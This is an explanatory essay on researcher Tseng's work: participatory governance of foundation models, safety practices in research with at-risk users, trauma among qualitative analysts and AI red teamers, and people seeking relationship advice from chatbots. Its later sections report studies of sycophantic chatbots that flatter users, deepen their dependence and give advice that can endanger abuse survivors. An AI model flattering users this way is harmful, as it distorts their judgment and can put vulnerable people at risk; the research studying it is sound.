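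OpenAI addressed one of Suresh and colleagues' complaints, that nobody could see how public input affected a model, by publishing the input and describing how it led to changes in the rules. But the company chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it warned that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely. The effort has very wide reach but remains below the participatory ceiling because participants could not require OpenAI to do anything.

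Anthropic's current rules, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), also leave the final decision with the company. The document credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique on the *California Law Review*'s website, uses "Anthropic decides" to sum up the document's answer to who decides.

Public ownership is another way to combine reach with control. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly revise the rules of a national foundation model, with Denmark as the example. If a disagreement persists, the rules would include the minority's wording beside the majority's. In simulations, the process withstood bad faith from half the citizens as long as three-quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. The simulations can't show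 whether real citizens would take part or accept the outcome. Still, the proposal partly addresses each reason for the ceiling, because it would remove the corporate owner and narrow "everyone" to one country.

### Changing a model someone else owns

The case for the subfloor depends on whether a field-level body can change a model it does not own, and that depends on what kind of access the body has to the model.

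A group can change its own copy of an open model. The patient groups in the clinical example could train a transcription model on more dialects, test it and keep using it even if the original developer lost interest. Their version would still have flaws from the original training, and they would need money to maintain it as newer models appeared.

A body with a say over a closed commercial model mostly controls what is built around the model. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia to build an interface on top of a language model. In two workshops, the editors discussed AI-generated text and turned their professional judgment into a written standard for the model's output. This gave them real influence over the application, but the researchers note that commercial models come with their developers' values built in,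 and that few institutions can afford to build a competitive model from scratch.

Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) see the same limit in journalism. In *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, they argue that journalists want a say in verification and accountability, but vendors often invite feedback only on surface features. Their ten interviews, all at one European newsroom, also suggest that staff judge participation by whether it gives them real influence and counts as legitimate work.

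A field has to bargain to change the underlying commercial model. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) argues that a federation of communities can govern technology it doesn't own by pooling the expertise to audit and oversee it. The paper concedes that the federation has only partial control when there is a single supplier. An audit may reveal a fault, but the supplier has little reason to fix it if its customers can't switch to another.

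In Suresh and colleagues' copyright case, publishers would instead apply pressure by licensing their work together and withholding it from companies that refused to pay. This would work only if enough publishers held out, and the largest have the most to gain from separate deals. Tseng and colleagues' plan lets members sign such deals, which makes the alliance easier to join but weakens its threat to withhold data. A field-level body can change its own copy of a model or the way its members use one, but none of these projects has yet forced a change in a commercial foundation model.

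Other critics focus on the work participation requires. *Participatory AI* (2025) finds that the subfloor proposal stops "short of a comprehensive design process." *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, adds that participation takes time and expertise that employers rarely pay for. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers in the field repeatedly identify gaps in participation and propose better institutional mechanisms without explaining why the gaps persist.

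Suresh and colleagues anticipated much of this, warning that powerful organizations could use a subfloor for show, that a very large one could concentrate power again, and that people with little power might end up doing more unpaid work. They also left open who would be responsible when a fault in the foundation harmed someone through an application. These problems don't defeat the proposal, but they make a small, funded trial more useful now than another general framework. The KUOW project could be such a trial if it lets the station's staff reject a tool as well as comment on it.

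### Alignment, catastrophic risk and pauses

Tseng works on the sociotechnical side of AI governance, and in 2025 she helped organize a CHI workshop on it. Her work is also relevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow intended values, because human ratings and written principles are both alignment methods. She is concerned with who chooses those values and who can change them later.

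Tseng comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk in a passage of the 2024 paper. She and her co-authors write that foundation models attract "tremendous hype under the banner of artificial general intelligence," and that governing them can require people to speculate about risks far from their own lives. They recommend asking communities about harms they already experience. This advice is about how to involve the public and doesn't imply a view on how likely a catastrophe is.

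In the 2024 paper, the journalism study and her August 2026 interview, Tseng takes no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or whether companies should pause its development. The framework gives communities a right to refuse a model, but only for use in their own setting. A clinic could reject transcription software, for example, while its developer went on to train a more powerful model. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the public control over whether such models are developed, through a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

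## Emotional risks for chatbot users, AI testers and researchers

Tseng's research on partner abuse depends on people's accounts of it, and both giving and studying those accounts take a toll. She discussed this problem in an October 2025 talk, summarized in the University of Washington's *Participation and Expertise in Designing Digital Safety* (2025). In detailed research, survivors repeatedly revisit one of the worst moments of their lives, and researchers take in large amounts of other people's pain. Tseng wanted to know how to respect both groups and still produce rigorous science. Her work on AI raises similar concerns about people who test chatbots and people who confide in them.

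### Research as an intervention

*SoK* (Bellini, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers protect "at-risk users," people who are more likely to be attacked or would be hurt more by an attack. They include abuse survivors, political activists and children. The team started with an existing set of 127 papers, screened 3,948 newer ones and ended up with 196. One researcher recorded the risks and safety practices in each paper, and a second checked the results.

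They found 14 risks, ten to participants or the groups they belong to and four to researchers. An abuser may insist on attending an interview. A participant who removes spyware during a study may provoke worse abuse, and a court may order researchers to hand over what a participant told them. Abusers can also learn from the published paper. Researchers may face harassment, surveillance, legal trouble or vicarious trauma, the distress that builds up from repeated exposure to other people's trauma.

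The 196 papers contained 36 distinct safety practices, but only 32 papers clearly explained what the researchers did, who did it and why. Another 53 reported no safety practices, 19 mentioned only an ethics board's approval, and 56 gave the subject a sentence or two. A team that reported nothing may still have worked safely, but new researchers can't learn from precautions left out of a paper. Bellini and her co-authors had themselves met reviewers who wanted such details removed.

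To fill the gap, the paper's 12 authors spent nine months pooling their own experience in 57 written accounts. They agreed that "research should be treated as an intervention," because even a survey can affect the people who answer it. They then settled on six strategies:

- Consult people who know the group before fixing the plan.
- Work out who might attack the participants or the study, and how.
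- Choose the least risky method that can answer the question.
- Let participants decide how to manage their own risks.
- Make sure the research benefits them.
- Protect the data, and check publications for details that could identify someone or help an attacker.

In these accounts, the right precaution depended heavily on the setting. In one study of low-income women in deeply patriarchal communities, researchers let participants bring a husband or mother-in-law to the interview, since excluding the relative could have been more dangerous. In another, two researchers did their own transcription of interviews with political campaign workers so that no outside company would hear the recordings. Tseng's team wanted to understand abusers but didn't know how to approach them safely, so for the forum study they took the lower-risk option of reading what people had already posted in public.

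Bellini and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding direct contact has a drawback. An advocate can describe a survivor's problems without making the survivor relive them, but some groups, such as sex workers, have reason to distrust people who speak for them. The strategies also rest on the judgment of 12 researchers and on papers from mostly Western settings. The review didn't test whether studies that follow the strategies cause less harm.

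### What software could take over

Precautions for participants don't protect the researcher who reads every transcript. Qualitative researchers usually read their material closely and label passages by theme, which they call coding. In *Mitigating Trauma in Qualitative Research Infrastructure*, Tseng, Ristenpart and Dell (2024) explored whether software could make this work less distressing. They built a "design provocation," a prototype meant to draw out opinions, and showed it to people who had analyzed painful material.

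The prototype let analysts train a personal model to recognize subjects they found traumatic, or start from a trusted colleague's model. The software counted how many passages on those subjects an analyst had read, estimated how many remained, and suggested a break after a certain number. It also suggested labels for passages.

Several participants disliked the idea of machine help with labeling. "If you go too fast, it feels like you're sanitizing someone's experience," one said. Others worried that student assistants would accept the software's labels without checking them. They preferred to use the suggestions to question their own definitions, for example by noticing that they had applied a label differently in two projects.

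The estimates of upcoming material were more popular because analysts can't know what is in a document they haven't read. With a warning, they could schedule a difficult transcript for a day when they had time for a run or a therapy appointment. But a count is a poor measure of distress. One participant, trained in social work, said a single graphic description might affect her more than repeated uses of the word "assault."

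The software could also miss a disturbing passage, or put an analyst on edge by warning of one that never came. To correct it, the analyst would have to label more of the material the tool was supposed to help with. Participants wanted help taking breaks but expected to dismiss the reminders, as one participant already did with screen-time notifications on a phone.

Sharing the load within a team was harder, because a supervisor would have to know that an analyst had survived sexual assault to avoid assigning them accounts of it. One participant feared that someone would build "a profile on my ability to handle trauma."

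Newer language models could probably find distressing passages with much less training from the analyst, but they couldn't predict how a passage would affect a particular reader on a bad day. Model-written summaries of the transcripts would spare researchers more reading, but might omit the hesitations and contradictions that make an interview worth analyzing. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025) argues that AI should support interpretation without replacing it, and should run locally so that sensitive interviews stay under the researcher's control. This control matters especially for survivors, whose abusers may be looking for the same information. The reactions to the prototype show what analysts might accept, but not whether the tool would reduce trauma.

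### The strain of testing AI

AI red teamers also work with disturbing material, and they have to help produce it. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) proposed a one-day workshop on the people who do this work. Tseng was one of the 12 organizers, along with the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the researcher leading OpenAI's red-teaming efforts.

The proposal reports no findings. Its organizers asked what counts as red teaming, what older kinds of work can teach about how companies recruit and employ testers, and how organizations can protect testers from harm. Testers may be employees, contracted experts, volunteers or crowd workers, and non-disclosure agreements often hide their work. The organizers' concern came from research that found repeated exposure to harmful content can psychologically harm content moderators and crowd workers.

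That comparison is useful but incomplete, because moderators judge what other people have made, while testers act as adversaries. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also draws on other professions. It treats testers' unmet mental health needs as a workplace safety problem and proposes measures for both employers and individuals. The measures for employers are important because the analysts who tried Tseng's prototype expected to ignore advice to rest.

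Automation could reduce testers' exposure. But *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard measure of successful red teaming, so a company would struggle to show that replacing people with automation didn't cause it to miss more faults. The paper recommends automation that supports testers' judgment and protects their wellbeing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gray and Suh, 2024) calls for computer scientists and social scientists to study red teaming together, because companies and regulators already rely on it as a safeguard.

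Direct evidence about testers is still limited, and it shows benefits as well as harms. In one experiment, 20 people in South Korea who faced prejudice for attending less prestigious colleges tested AI for that prejudice. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a stronger sense of agency. Automating their part would have prevented the distress but also removed the gain in agency. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) again made testers' wellbeing a workshop topic, which suggests that the questions from 2024 remain open.

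### Asking a chatbot about a relationship

Far more people encounter emotional risks as ordinary chatbot users than as AI testers or researchers. Psychosocial AI is the use of AI for emotional, social or relationship support. A Pew survey found that one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026).

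Tseng and Liang recruited 25 people who used AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships. They collected 90 example prompts through a questionnaire and interviewed 17 of the participants. People gave the chatbot roles such as Interpreter, Therapist and Executive, each with different benefits and risks.

Interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) describe different ways of using AI for help with relationships. A participant called Richard believed his parents saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they were afraid his grief would overwhelm him. He used it to reconsider what other people meant, and became more willing to talk to his parents. Another participant, Jimmy, treated AI as a tutor in approaching his girlfriend and handed over part of the decision by repeatedly asking what his next move should be.

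Tseng and Liang focused on the risks of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, and overreliance, where users give its advice too much weight. Participants tried to manage these risks while still getting help. They had folk theories, or informal beliefs about how the AI worked, and adjusted their prompts to overcome its limits. For example, a user who thinks a chatbot always takes their side might ask it to argue their partner's case, though the chatbot would still have only the user's account of that partner.

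In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, one participant complained that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear." Others valued its affirmation, often because they lacked similar support from people. One said that looking for affirming resources about being a trans man could be disheartening, and that some of the hostility came from within the LGBTQ community.

Tseng and Liang addressed their recommendations to designers of human-AI interaction, AI safety researchers and sociotechnical researchers, to help them build AI that supports healthier relationships between people. Their sample of current users suits that purpose, because these users can reveal roles and tactics that designers haven't anticipated. The sample can't show how common those uses are. It also leaves out people who never tried a chatbot, and probably misses many who gave up after bad advice.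 Interviews can't establish that the tactics work either, since users who failed to notice bad advice couldn't report it.

For *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had recently ended a romance or close friendship and asked how AI might help. Participants wanted a neutral second opinion, help with planning and wording, and company afterward, though they also had concerns about involving AI. Many of their answers describe what they hoped AI could do rather than what it had done for them.

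### Preserving the benefits or restricting the advice

Tseng told Pistorius that she tries to preserve what people gain from a technology, even when it is overhyped or carries safety risks. She said a chatbot can help someone think through a situation or rehearse a difficult conversation, but in other cases it is unclear what a chatbot, or even another person, should do. On this view, designers should keep the useful conversations and reduce chatbots' flattery and users' dependence on them.

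The strongest reason to do so is that many users have few alternatives. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* argues against turning to AI first but acknowledges that therapy may be unaffordable and that shame can keep people from confiding in friends. A blanket restriction would hurt those users most. Some might turn instead to forums like the ones Tseng studied, where people encouraged others to spy on their partners.

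The case for restriction is most persuasive when a user is leaving an abuser. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) analyzed English-language conversations from two existing datasets. They found that chatbots' advice put people at risk of harm, particularly people ending relationships that involved IPV. The analysis was exploratory and can't show what users did next. They want providers to work with IPV experts, but they don't recommend a ban. They also observe that people have kept seeking this support from chatbots despite providers' and regulators' attempts to curb it.

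Experiments on flattery give another reason for limits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and compared it with a version that was not sycophantic. Flattery made people less inclined to act for the other person's benefit and more dependent on the AI. This could be especially dangerous if the user is the abuser, because the chatbot, like some forum users, might approve of checking a partner's phone.

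Both positions depend on whether users can spot bad advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence. In one study, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. In another, they rarely adopted moral advice that was poorly justified. People therefore don't accept everything an AI tells them, but even well-justified advice, such as changing a password, can be unsafe for a survivor of abuse.

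Users may also prefer a flattering chatbot because it is easy to talk to and makes them feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked the sycophantic version over more balanced ones for these reasons, not for the quality of its advice. A warning label would do little for someone who already knows the chatbot is flattering and wants to keep talking.

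Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that drew on a personal survey, and the rest used one with neither feature. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did, so switching off its memory would probably not prevent attachment. The trial also supports designing chatbots to reduce risks. In a pilot with 119 people, the researchers saw the model heighten the emotion in some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions to stop this.

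*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines users of AI companions, chatbots built for ongoing personal relationships. People who saw the chatbot as a genuine companion, confided in it and deferred to it emotionally also tended to depend on it. Because these behaviors occurred together, the study can't show which caused which.

None of these experiments tested whether someone in an abusive relationship can recognize dangerous advice. Survivors know their abusers better than a chatbot does, but the clinic's clients often didn't know which technical weakness the abuser was using. A chatbot may have that information but still fail to ask how the abuser will react. Its habit of interpreting people's behavior generously brought Richard closer to his parents, but could persuade someone else that a controlling partner is merely worried.

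Tseng's approach is better supported for everyday relationship questions, because people report real benefits and designers can reduce some of the risks. When there are signs of abuse, the evidence supports tighter limits. A chatbot could still let the user talk and could explain the options, but hold back instructions for confronting a partner or cutting off their access until the user has considered how the partner is likely to react, preferably with a trained advocate. These conversations will be hard to recognize, because survivors often begin with a vague worry about a phone. The chat also needs protection, because a partner who can unlock the phone may be able to read the user's plan to leave.
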